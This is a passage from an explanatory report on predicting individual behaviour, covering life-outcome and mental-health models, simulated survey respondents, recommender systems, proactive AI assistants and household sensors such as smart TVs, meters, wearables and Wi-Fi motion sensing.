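A model that explains only 5% of the variance in an event can still identify people at much higher risk, so the 5% figures do not mean that these events are random. If 5% of caregivers lose their jobs, for example, a perfect model might give one person in ten a risk of 20% and everyone else a risk of 3.3%. The model identifies a group with six times the risk of the rest, yet it explains only about 5% of the variance, because even in the high-risk group four out of five people keep their jobs. A programme offering help could use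 such a model to decide whom to consider first.

Germans Savcisens and colleagues turned Danish national registers into a sequence of events for each person, such as jobs, income, moves and diagnoses. They trained life2vec on these sequences as if they were text, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The model estimated who would die within the next four years better than life tables and other machine-learning models did. It does not predict the date of anyone's death, although some news coverage suggested it did.

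Deaths may be easier to predict than layoffs because serious illness often appears in medical records years before death. The first sign of a layoff may be in the employer's accounts, which surveys of families don't cover.

### Forecasting mental health

In the study mentioned earlier, Balliu and colleagues followed 183 people with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks and fitted a separate model to each person's phone data. They report predicting symptom severity up to three weeks ahead while explaining at least 80% of the variance.

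This is far better than anything else described here, but some of the accuracy may come from how the scores were estimated. Participants completed assessments only from time to time, and the researchers estimated the scores in between by drawing a smooth curve through the measured ones. A smooth curve is easy to extend, and the estimated score for a given day depends partly on the next assessment, which a real forecaster would not have yet. A fairer test would score the forecasts only against new assessments and compare them with a rule that predicts no change.

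### Simulated individuals

Researchers have recently begun asking language models to answer questions as a particular person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave a model the transcripts and had it complete surveys in each person's place. They reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

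The 85% figure is the model's accuracy divided by the consistency of people's own answers. The model correctly predicted about 69% of participants' answers. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 81% of the time, and 69 divided by 81 is 85%. This adjustment is reasonable because no model should be expected to predict answers that people change at random.

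A model may also answer accurately without capturing much about the individual. In 2025, researchers including Olivier Toubia ran 19 studies with "digital twins", models given a person's answers to a long series of survey questions. The twins were about 75% accurate, but models given only demographic details were equally accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2. On many questions most people give similar answers, so a model can score well by describing a typical person. Correlation is a better measure of how well a model captures differences between people, and the extra personal detail did improve it.

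*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained for this purpose on questionnaires, essays, social media posts and published experiments. In the main test, Chiron was given part of a person's record and answered multiple-choice questions about the rest. Its accuracy averaged 50.4% across 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general-purpose models.

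Most of the "behaviour" in this test consists of answers to questionnaires. A typical task is to predict some of a person's answers to a personality test from their other answers. The number of answer options varies, so the average of 50.4% is hard to interpret. Chiron scored 76% on a narcissism questionnaire and 29% on one about humour.

Chiron's best score, 89%, was for bloggers. Another language model had extracted statements about the bloggers from their posts, then written both the questions and the correct answers. The score therefore measures how closely Chiron's answers match another model's description of a blogger, which may differ from what the blogger does.

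Chiron also had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same kinds of questions in 25 of the domains, so it could learn which answers are common. In those domains, it led the best general-purpose model by about 10 percentage points (52.2% against 42.5%). In the four domains left out of this training, it led by only about 2 points (39.1% against 37.0%). Ye and colleagues also switched off the general-purpose models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

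For psychological traits and states, Chiron's scores from people's writing correlated with their self-reports at 0.390 on average, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for the general-purpose models. This means Chiron would rank about 63% of pairs of people correctly, against 60% to 61% for the other models. The highest correlation, 0.64, was for anxiety, in texts people wrote about their worries during the Covid-19 pandemic. For the Big Five, inferred from Reddit posts, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.34, no better than those from Facebook Likes in 2013.

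The same model did much better with groups. When Ye and colleagues had it simulate participants in 15 experiments it had not seen in training, it got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of 42 comparisons. The model may therefore be useful for predicting which of two messages will work better on average, even though it gets individual people's answers wrong about half the time.

### Why routine is easier than rare events

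A model can learn a person's routine from their own past. After a few months, it has data on a dozen or so of their Monday mornings, and one wrong prediction has little effect on the next. The person's past contains no examples of a first divorce or a first arrest, so the model has to rely on other people with similar histories, most of whom did not divorce or get arrested.

Turning points make prediction harder still, because they change the routine itself. Cuttone and colleagues show the weekly schedule of one participant who moved to a new home in week 20 of the study. A model trained on the first 19 weeks would have kept predicting a return to the old address every evening. A few weeks of new data would have corrected this, but by then the move would already have been known. A model can fail in this way and still have a high average score, because most weeks are ordinary.

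To judge whether better models would help, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, suggest comparing the best existing method with the estimated limit of predictability. Better algorithms are worth the effort only if the gap is wide. For the next place a person visits, simple rules reach about 40% accuracy and the estimated limit is about 70%, so there appears to be room for improvement, although errors in estimating the limit make it hard to say how much. The prospects look worse for life outcomes. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used very different methods, but their predictions resembled each other more than they resembled what happened to the families. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information, which a better algorithm cannot supply.

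More data of the same kind has limited value too. Another year of location history would improve a model's estimate of where someone usually has lunch, but it would not reveal a restaurant they have never visited. Different kinds of data can help much more. *Predicting Next Useful Location With Context-Awareness* cites an estimate that periodic routine explains 50–70% of movement and social ties another 10–30%, so records of a person's friends may help explain trips that the person's own history cannot.

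Some events are hard to predict only because the predictor lacks the right records. A person's first trip to Japan is almost impossible to foresee from years of phone locations, but the airline that sold the ticket knows the date. An employer may know about a layoff months before the employee does. A limit on predictability therefore depends on the records used as well as the person, and an organisation with different records may be able to predict the same person much more accurately. Other events, such as a chance meeting or an accident, leave no trace in anyone's records until they happen.

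## Predicting what a user will ask for next

Most commercial predictions about individuals look only minutes ahead. When someone opens a shopping, video or music app, the service estimates what they will search for, open or buy next, and it usually finds out within seconds whether it was right. Engineers state the task as a conditional probability. For every action a that the user might take, the model estimates

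P(a | past actions, context),

where the context includes the time of day, the device and the page the user is on.

Predicting what a user will ask for next leaves more room for error than predicting an eviction. A screen of ten suggestions succeeds if the user wants one of them, and a bad suggestion does almost no harm. The service can also learn from a huge number of other people who recently faced similar choices.

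### Filling one person's gaps with other people's records

Suppose an outdoor shop has five customers. In the table, 1 means the customer bought the item and 0 means they saw it but did not buy it. The shop has never shown Eve a stove.

| | Boots | Tent | Stove | Cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 |

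Two of the other four customers bought a stove, so a shop that knew nothing about Eve would estimate a 50% chance that she wants one. Ana, Ben and Cal bought boots and a tent, as Eve did, and two of those three bought a stove, which raises the estimate to 67%. Only Ana and Ben also match Eve on the cookbook. Both bought a stove, which would raise the estimate to 100%, but two people are too few to make that estimate reliable.

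Each extra detail makes the matches closer but leaves fewer of them. A shop with 100 million customers can match Eve on many more purchases before no matching customers are left, which is a large part of why big datasets help. This method, called collaborative filtering, doesn't require a theory of camping or any record of Eve looking at a stove.

Real tables are almost entirely blank because each person sees only a small part of a large catalogue. Services therefore compress them, much as Kosinski and colleagues compressed their table of Likes. The model gives each person and each item a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and fills in a blank based on how well the person's numbers match the item's.

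### From a catalogue to a screen

A large service cannot run its best model on every item each time someone opens the app. It first retrieves a shortlist with a fast method, such as comparing embeddings, and then ranks the shortlist with a model that needs more computation. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe such a system at Meta in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Services like this can have billions of items in their catalogues and tens of thousands on the shortlist.

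For each item on the shortlist, the ranking model estimates the chance of several responses, such as liking it, skipping it or watching to the end. The company gives each response a weight, and an item's score is the sum of each chance multiplied by its weight. If a completed view has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5, a video with a 40% chance of completion and a 2% chance of a share scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Another with chances of 30% and 6% scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and goes first, although the user is less likely to finish it. The order of a feed therefore reflects the company's aims as well as its predictions.

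The service then logs what it showed and how the user responded, and trains the model on the new records. Zhai and colleagues' system learns from examples as they arrive. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that each training cycle at Netflix covers 2 trillion behaviour tokens, each a recorded event. That is about as many tokens as in the text used to train a major language model. Netflix has to retrain regularly because tastes, seasons and the catalogue change.

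Predictions about the next few minutes also lose accuracy quickly. To save money, many services compute recommendations in advance and store them. The Netflix researchers measured the resulting loss in accuracy with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a model 1 point for putting the right title first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages the points. When they delayed the predictions by 24 hours, the score for short-term viewing fell by 31%, and with a 48-hour delay it fell by 41%. The score for long-term taste never fell by more than 4%. Predicting what someone will do tonight therefore requires data from today, while last week's records are enough to work out which genres they like.

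### What the logs leave out

The logs contain responses only to what the system showed. Suppose that over 1,000 visits, the outdoor shop shows a stove 900 times and a cookbook 100 times. Visitors click on the stove 45 times, or in 5% of showings, and on the cookbook 10 times, or in 10% of showings. A model that counts clicks without accounting for showings will estimate that people are 4.5 times as likely to want the stove, and the shop will show stoves even more often.

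If the shop knows how likely it was to show each item, it can divide the clicks by that probability. This gives 45/0.9 = 50 for the stove and 10/0.1 = 100 for the cookbook, which are the clicks to expect if it had shown each item on all 1,000 visits. The correction works if chance alone decided who saw what. If the shop showed the cookbook mainly to keen cooks, it needs a separate probability for each kind of visitor. An item that it never shows has no clicks to correct, so the shop can learn about it only by showing it to some people. Services can do this at random for a small share of visits, although some of the suggestions will be worse.

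The same gap distorts tests on old logs. If a new model suggests a book that Eve would have loved but the old system never showed her, the test counts the suggestion as a mistake because she had no chance to click on it. Such tests favour models that resemble the system that produced the logs.

Zhai and colleagues gave their ranking model every item the system showed a user, along with the user's response, so that it could tell items the user skipped from items they never saw. When they gave it only the items people had engaged with, its predictions of what people would consume got clearly worse. Neither version has any responses to learn from for items that nobody saw.

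According to *GEMs* (2026), a model's gains on old data do not necessarily carry over to real users. Companies therefore rely on live tests, which give the new model to randomly chosen users. The paper describes a seven-day test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou that gave 5% of users the new system and another 5% a simpler one.

### Treating actions as words

For about a decade, most large recommenders relied on thousands of features, many designed by hand, such as how often a person had clicked on videos about a given topic. Zhai and colleagues found that these models stopped improving once they reached a certain size. Their replacement uses the user's history directly, as a sequence such as "video 1, liked; video 2, skipped; video 3, watched to the end". Each entry is a token, and the model processes the sequence much as a language model processes words. For retrieval, it predicts the next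 item the user will respond well to. To rank a particular item, the model adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the user's response.

The researchers scored retrieval by hit rate, which is how often the user's next choice was among the model's top guesses. With 100 guesses, the old system had a hit rate of 29.0% and the new one 36.9%. With 500 guesses, the rates were 55.5% and 62.4%. A version that used only the content of the items had a hit rate of 11.6% with 100 guesses, so records of who responded to what were much more informative than descriptions of the items. These tests have the bias towards the old system described above.

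Zhai and colleagues measured ranking error with normalised entropy, on which 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average response rate for everyone. On the main engagement measure, the error fell from 0.498 to 0.485. In a live test, the new model raised engagement by 12.4% and consumption by 4.4%. They report that a fall of 0.001 generally improves the company's headline measures by about 0.5%. Small improvements in ranking matter because they change which few items reach the top of the screen, and hardly anyone scrolls through the rest.

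A rise in engagement shows that better predictions changed what people did in the app, because users were randomly assigned to models. But it is not evidence that the system changed their minds, since they may just have been quicker to find things they already wanted.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, trained language models on what people write about themselves, using 5.5 million user logs from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon. In one task, the model is given a person's past purchases and a profile, and picks the next item from a list. In another, it predicts what someone did next in a described situation. A language model wrote both the situations and the answers from the person's posts, so a high score partly reflects agreement with another model's interpretation of those posts, as with the bloggers in Chiron's test.

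### Returns to scale

More computing power improves these predictions, at a steep price. In the tests by Zhai and colleagues, the hit rate with 100 guesses followed

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 ln(C),

where C is the computing power used for training each day. Multiplying C by ten adds 0.0195 × ln(10), or about 4.5 percentage points. On this curve, getting from 37% to 60% would take more than 100,000 times the computing power. Over a year, their largest model already needed nearly as much as the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

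Later work finds similar curves elsewhere. *SessionRec* (2025) predicts everything a user will choose in their next visit, rather than only the next item. On records from about 400 million users of the Chinese app Meituan, its accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the training data grew by the same factor. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to recommendation models, and in every case the fall in error with scale fit a power law. The model's design may matter less than its scale. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) found that a standard transformer did about as well as a model of the Meta design 1.5 times its size.

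No hit rate can rise for ever, and Xu and colleagues at Netflix fitted a curve that levels off:

P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a).

Here P is the mean reciprocal rank, N is the number of parameters in the model, P₀ is the ceiling, and N₀ and a determine how quickly P approaches the ceiling as N grows. This curve fitted better than a logarithmic one for every kind of viewing studied. The estimated ceiling was 0.31 for long-term taste, about the score of a model that always puts the right title third. It was 0.60 for short-term viewing, and effectively 1 for choices that depend mostly on timing or availability, such as watching a show that has just come out. Like the limits on predicting movement, these ceilings apply only to the data and scoring method used.

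Predictions of short-term viewing were already close to their ceiling, so a bigger model would help little there, but predictions of long-term taste could still improve. In a week-long trial on the traffic of a million users, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 22.5% higher than one with 2 million on long-term taste, but only 7.4% higher on choices driven by timing. The gain was largest, at 28.1%, for titles too new to have a viewing history. The larger model also had a new training objective and used descriptions of the titles, so size does not explain the whole difference. Users never saw the new model's suggestions in this trial, so it did not test whether the suggestions would influence what they watched.

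In advertising, better predictions directly increase revenue. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports live tests of four model sizes. The smallest model, with 30 million parameters, raised revenue by 2.13%, and the largest, with 320 million, by 4.43%. Letting a mid-sized model consider more candidates before choosing had a similar effect, so a company can raise revenue by using more computing power either during training or each time it serves an advertisement.

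Still, the benefits are uneven. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes 30-day tests of an improved version of the Meta design on a video platform with billions of daily users. Consumption, which includes watch time, rose by 4.11%, and various engagement measures rose by about 2% to 8%. But the two headline measures, from a category that includes visits and daily users, rose by only 0.217% and 0.037%. Better predictions affected what people did in the app much more than whether they opened it, though an app that billions of people already use daily has little room to grow.

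### Predicting from the whole screen

Software that monitors a user's screen can collect data on both their email and their video viewing, while an email or video app has little data on the other activity. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes screenshots and turns them into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. After one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, the program inferred that he might need to rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the program retrieves related statements and revises them. For example, it can produce the statement "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" after twice recording someone reading such recipes at work.

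To test the program, 18 people each gave it 200 of their emails and judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% of the statements as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. Simpler versions that could not look up earlier statements were about as accurate (73% to 74%), probably because an inbox makes it easy to say true but obvious things about its owner. Participants still preferred the full version's statements in side-by-side comparisons.

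The researchers call the confidence scores well calibrated, based on a Brier score of 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. But a program that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would score almost the same, 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. The scores may therefore be accurate on average without being much use for separating true statements from false ones.

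One participant's program mistook a phishing email for evidence of the participant's interests, which means that anyone who can email a person can influence what such a program infers about them. Another participant was surprised to see statements that named their friends, who had not agreed to take part.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, predicted people's next actions using 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, taken over four weeks in 2021. A language model that can read images turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening a chat or scrolling through a shop, each covering about 15 seconds. The researchers trained a model called LongNAP on two weeks of a person's records and tested it on the fourth week. Given the last 16 actions (about four minutes), it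 predicted the next eight (about two minutes).

LongNAP first writes a short note on what the user seems to be doing and uses it to search its earlier notes. It then revises the note and makes a prediction. During training, another language model compares the prediction with what the user did and scores it from 0 to 1, and LongNAP learns to make predictions that score higher. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the prediction got the main activity right but some details or the order wrong.

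LongNAP's predictions scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tried. Only 17.1% of its predictions scored at least 0.5. When it made 20 attempts, at least one scored that high 36.3% of the time. In the 10% of cases where its attempts agreed most closely, 25.9% of single predictions scored at least 0.5. Its highest average for any one person was 0.46, which it reached for two people, one of whom used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys.

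The figures could be too high or too low. The same language model provided the training signal and scored the test, so LongNAP may have learned to suit that model's scoring, although two of the researchers also preferred its predictions in 79% of their comparisons. The researchers did not compare it with a simple rule predicting that the user will keep doing the same thing, which works surprisingly well for location. On the other hand, they used a small model and stopped training while it was still improving. A company with more users and more computing power could probably do better.

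### When a guess is good enough to act on

Whether 26% is good enough depends on what the software does with the guess. Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, b the benefit if they do and c the cost if they do not. Acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. If doing nothing is worth 0, the software should act when

p > c/(b + c).

If an assistant saves the user 1 unit of trouble when it is right and causes 4 units when it is wrong, acting helps on average only when its confidence is above 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. At 70% confidence, acting would save 0.7 units on average but cause 1.2, a net loss of 0.5. If a mistake causes only 0.1 units of trouble, as with a suggestion the user can ignore, the threshold falls to about 9%. Recommenders can therefore be useful even when they are wrong most of the time, but software that spends money or sends messages needs to be right nearly always.

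The assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their 2025 program uses a slightly fuller rule, which also includes m, the harm of failing to help when the user wanted it. The threshold then becomes c/(b + c + m). With b = 1, c = 4 and m = 1, it falls from 80% to 67%. A language model estimates all of these quantities, so the rule depends on the accuracy of its estimates. The assistant still made too many suggestions, because the rule evaluates each one separately and ignores how annoying repeated suggestions become. The researchers had to limit it to one suggestion a minute. In a five-day trial with five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or of the researchers' acquaintances, two found the assistant valuable enough to ask to keep it.

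By this rule, acting on even LongNAP's most confident predictions is justified only if the harm from a mistake is less than about a third of the benefit from a success (0.26/0.74 = 0.35). Opening an app in advance meets this condition, but replying to a friend does not. Single, routine actions may be much easier to predict than a sequence of eight.

The rule also assumes that the user benefits when the prediction is correct. Shaikh and colleagues note in the 2026 study that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want software that helps them do it. LongNAP could correctly predict that the person will open a video app instead of finishing a report, but an assistant that opened the app for them would be unhelpful. Companies may also get b wrong by counting their own revenue as part of the benefit.

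### Assistants that start without a prompt

OpenAI brought these ideas to market in 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, which prepared a morning briefing on topics it expected the user to care about. *ChatGPT Pulse Delivers Curated News and Insights to Help Professionals Stay Informed* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) reported that Pulse drew on past conversations and could use a connected calendar and email. Less than a year later, *ChatGPT rinnova le attività programmate con l’arrivo di Scheduled Tasks* (2026), a report on an Italian technology site, said that OpenAI would remove Pulse by 1 July 2026 as it introduced a new section for scheduled tasks.

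Scheduled tasks require much less guessing, because the user says in advance what they want. Someone can ask ChatGPT to watch a web page or a connected app and alert them only when something important changes, or to summarise their investments after the markets close. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced that paying users on some plans could have a task start when a new Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. A person who sets up such a task gives the company a more reliable guide to what they will want next than a model could infer from their clicks. They also give the company access to messages from people who may not use ChatGPT.

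OpenAI has since returned to software that acts without being asked. In September 2026 it launched Dots for subscribers to its Pro plan, and on 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Dots as proactive agents. They can sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. Plus users in the United States also gained a separate feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT after the user approves them.

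Asking for approval reduces the harm from a wrong guess, but only if the user reads what they are approving. If an assistant fills a basket and waits, the user can reject a mistake after a glance instead of paying for unwanted goods. When the benefit of a correct guess (b) is 1, reducing the harm from a wrong one (c) from 4 to 0.25 lowers the confidence needed to act from 80% to 20%, so an assistant with the same accuracy can attempt many more things.

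## The Internet of Things as a layer of sensors

Phones and online accounts leave gaps in the record of a person's day. A phone charging in the kitchen collects little about its owner asleep upstairs, but the owner's watch may be measuring their pulse, and the electricity meter will register the power used when they get up and boil the kettle. Such devices are part of the Internet of Things: everyday objects with sensors, and sometimes motors or switches, that send data over a network.

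IoT Analytics, a market research firm, estimates the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, with 45% of them in businesses. That leaves about 11.6 billion elsewhere, or 1.4 for each person on Earth. The firm forecasts 39 billion connected devices in 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025).

Other firms' totals are very different. TechInsights' *Global Connected and IoT Device Installed Base Forecast 2018–2028* puts the total at 32 billion devices at the end of 2023, but it includes mobile computing. Saunders and Kasujee (2026), in *IoT forecast*, expect only 8.4 billion connections by 2034. The firms evidently count different things. Many of the devices, such as factory pumps, reveal nothing about anyone's private life.

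A sensor measures its surroundings, while an actuator changes them. A smart thermostat does both, measuring the temperature and switching the boiler on. Actuators usually record what they do, so a smart lock's log also shows when someone came home. Whoever controls a lock or a heater can also affect the people in the house directly, without having to predict their behavior or persuade them.

### From a television screen to an advertiser

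A door sensor shows the path a reading usually takes. When the door opens, a magnet moves away from a switch, and the sensor sends a short radio message to a hub in the home. The hub passes the message over the internet to the manufacturer's servers, which store it under the customer's account and send an alert to the customer's phone. The manufacturer may then share the record with other companies or the police.

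Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, measured much of this path for Samsung and LG televisions in the UK and the US. Both brands use automatic content recognition, software that identifies what is on the screen. According to the companies' documents, LG's software captures the picture every 10 milliseconds and Samsung's every 500 milliseconds. The software reduces the captures to fingerprints, short codes calculated from the content. It seems to send these fingerprints in batches through the home router, every 15 seconds for LG and every minute for Samsung.

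The company's server compares each fingerprint with a library of films, programmes and advertisements. A match shows what the household was watching and when. The companies use these viewing records to sort viewers into audience segments that advertisers can target.

Signing out of the television's user account did not change the traffic. The researchers therefore suspect that the companies link a household's viewing through the television's advertising identifier, a code advertisers use to recognise a device, or through the home's internet address.

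The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers inferred what the televisions were doing from how much data they exchanged with the recognition servers. In an hour of broadcast television in the UK, the LG set exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes. It exchanged about 4,300 when showing the picture from a laptop or games console connected by cable, but only 264 during Netflix or YouTube, the same as on its home page. Recognition therefore appears to run even when people use the television as a monitor, but not inside those two apps. The server can only match what is in its library, so it should recognise a film playing on a connected laptop but not a private letter open on it.

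In the US, recognition also ran on the manufacturers' own free streaming channels. It stopped in both countries after the researchers changed every advertising and tracking setting they could find, 11 on the LG set and six on the Samsung.

### Meters, speakers and cars

An electricity meter measures only a household's total consumption, but changes in the total give clues to which appliances are running. If it jumps from 200 watts to 3,200 and falls back three minutes later, the cause is probably a kettle. A fridge causes smaller steps that repeat day and night. Inferring the use of individual appliances from the total is called load disaggregation. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to a method George Hart proposed in 1992.

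Appliance use suggests what people are doing. A kettle switched on at 3 a.m. suggests that someone is awake, and a week without cooking suggests that the family is away. Homes also tend to use more power when people are in, and *How good is good enough?* (2015) describes methods that use total power use alone to estimate whether a home is occupied, without any sensor inside it. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) points out that competitors may also be able to tell how a factory is doing from its consumption.

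How much a meter reveals depends on how often it takes a reading. A 3,000-watt kettle running for three minutes uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours. In half-hourly readings, that looks the same as a 300-watt appliance running for the full half hour. *A Fundamental Bound on Performance of Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2019) derives a minimum error for any method that estimates each appliance's use from the household total, and shows that a household can raise this minimum by changing when its appliances run. The paper leaves testing this against existing disaggregation software to future work.

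Voice assistants collect data that resembles a search history, because the recorded requests show what a person wanted. A smart speaker normally waits for its wake word, then sends the recording that follows to the company, whose software turns it into text and answers the request. The recording may also contain clues to the speaker's age, sex or mood, and to who else is in the room, whether or not the company uses them. Televisions can also collect speech, and one of the settings that Anselmi and colleagues switched off on the LG set was a "Voice information agreement".

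Cars have many more sensors. In the Salon commentary *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*, the legal scholar Anne Toomey McKenna writes that a car may record its speed and destination, who is in it, what they say, and their facial expressions, weight and heart rate. Some cars also copy text messages and contacts from a connected phone. Her list shows what is technically possible, but not how many cars do each of these things. In principle, a car's location data mostly repeat what the driver's phone already shows, but its seat sensors and cabin camera can reveal who was travelling together and how tired or distracted the driver was.

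### Bodies

People wear a watch for much of the day and often all night. In *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Erturk, Kamran and colleagues used Apple Watch and iPhone records from about 162,000 American volunteers to train a foundation model. Such a model learns from a large body of unlabelled data, and others can then adapt it to many tasks. Nearly all the researchers worked at Apple.

The model used 27 measures, including steps, resting heart rate, walking speed and wrist temperature at night. For each week, it received a table with 168 rows, one for each hour, and 54 columns, 27 for the measures and 27 to mark which values were missing. The data contained 15 million such weeks.

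The model learned to turn each week of a wearer's data into an embedding, as shopping services do with their customers. It was trained to give similar embeddings to two weeks from the same person and different embeddings to weeks from different people. It therefore learned what distinguishes one wearer from another without any medical information. The researchers then fitted a simple model to the embeddings for each of 57 tasks, using surveys and medical records for the correct answers.

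A model that also used the raw signal from the watch's pulse sensor estimated people's age to within 2.5 years on average and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.999. This accuracy is partly circular, because the watch had already used the wearer's age and sex to calculate some of the 27 measures.

Much simpler methods capture a lot of the same information. Erturk and colleagues' baseline used only the average and spread of each measure, along with age, sex and body mass index. The foundation model did better on 39 of 47 medical conditions and medications, but the median gain in AUC on those 39 was only 0.017. In *Beyond the Clinic* (2025), a general-purpose time-series model did worse than simple summaries on all ten health outcomes tested. A company that has only someone's daily steps and heart rate may therefore already have most of the information it needs to make such health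 predictions.

The Apple model detects a person's current state but does not forecast future states. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) argues that the next generation of models should follow people over long periods and anticipate health problems, but this is a proposal rather than a result. The training data are growing. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026) cites a heart-health model trained on data from 1.7 million people.

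### Wi-Fi as a motion sensor

Wi-Fi signals pass through and bounce off whatever is in a room, including people. Modern routers steer their signal towards each connected device. To do this, the router sends out a test signal, and each device replies with a compressed description of how the signal arrived, called beamforming feedback. This feedback changes when someone walks across the room. Devices send it unencrypted, so anyone nearby with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record it without the network's password.

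*Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) lists earlier systems that used this feedback to monitor breathing, recognise gestures and locate people indoors. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, tested whether it could also identify people carrying no device. They recorded 197 people walking through a room and had usable feedback for 161 of them. Each person walked normally 40 times. They trained a neural network on 80% of these walks, and it correctly identified the walker in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

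The network still identified people reliably when they carried a backpack or a crate, although it was trained only on recordings of them walking normally. To check whether it had learned something about the room at the time of each recording, the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room made just before each person came in. Its top two guesses included the person recorded before or after only 2.3% of the time, so it was responding to the people.

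This is still far from tracking strangers across a city. The network could only match a person to one of the 161 people in its training data, so it would have misidentified any stranger as one of them. Accuracy also fell, mostly to below 5%, when the researchers trained the network on feedback from one device and tested it on feedback from a device elsewhere. Participants could not wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Because each person took part for at most an hour, the network may have partly recognised their clothes or shoes, which would not help identify them a week later. The researchers list robustness over longer periods as an open question.

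Detecting movement is much easier, and it is already a mass-market product. The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* reports that the American internet provider began rolling out Xfinity Shield in August 2026. The service includes a free feature, which customers have to switch on, that alerts them when something disturbs the signal between their router and a fixed device, such as a thermostat. Comcast says the feature cannot identify anyone, but Comcast's terms allow it to give the information to third parties, for instance in a police investigation, without further notice to the customer. A log of movement can be sensitive even without names, because it shows when a home is empty.

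### People who agreed to nothing

Most of the people in the studies of Likes and phone logs had at least installed an app. Household sensors also record people who did not choose the device and may not know it is there. A guest's phone sends its name when it joins the Wi-Fi, and Google states that its Nest routers collect names such as "John's iPhone" and show them to the owner in an app. A smart speaker may record a child's question. Comcast warns that its motion detector may miss small children when it is set to ignore small pets, which means that the normal setting can detect them.

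Guests can leave their phones at home, but that does not protect them from sensors that detect the body itself. Todt and colleagues give the example of protesters who leave their phones behind to avoid tracking. If the Wi-Fi in a café on their route had recorded them on earlier days when they were carrying their phones, the operator could in principle recognise them by their walk on the day of the protest.

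Cameras record passers-by more directly. Doorbell cameras film the street, and smart glasses carry a camera wherever the wearer goes. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. In 2024 two Harvard students used a pair with PimEyes, a service that searches the web for a face, to identify strangers on the Boston subway. A small white light on the glasses shows when they are recording, but a stranger has to notice it and know what it means.

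According to MacRumors, which cites *The New York Times*, Meta has discussed letting its smart glasses identify people the wearer knows on its platforms, or strangers with public accounts. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that code for this had been in Meta's app since January 2026. The code turned faces into biometric signatures and also stored unrecognised faces on the user's device. Meta removed nearly all of it in June, a day after *WIRED* revealed it, and says it has made no decision about facial recognition. If Meta released such a feature, the wearer could consent to it, but the people in front of them would have no say.

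### What one more sensor is worth

A house with ten sensors does not give a company ten times as much information as a house with one. The value of another sensor is the uncertainty it removes about whatever the company wants to know, given what it knows already:

value = H(X | K) − H(X | K, S).

Here X is the unknown fact, K is the existing knowledge, S is the new sensor's reading and H is entropy, measured in bits as in the movement studies.

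Suppose a company wants to know whether someone who lives alone is at home, and there is a 50% chance that they are. The company's uncertainty is 1 bit. It can see whether the person's phone is on the home Wi-Fi, which gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the person is in or out. Checking this reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the phone provides 0.53 bits of information.

The company then adds an electricity meter, which is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the phone's. The two agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they are right almost 99% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. On average, 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain, so the meter removes 0.21 bits, less than half as much as the phone, although it is just as accurate.

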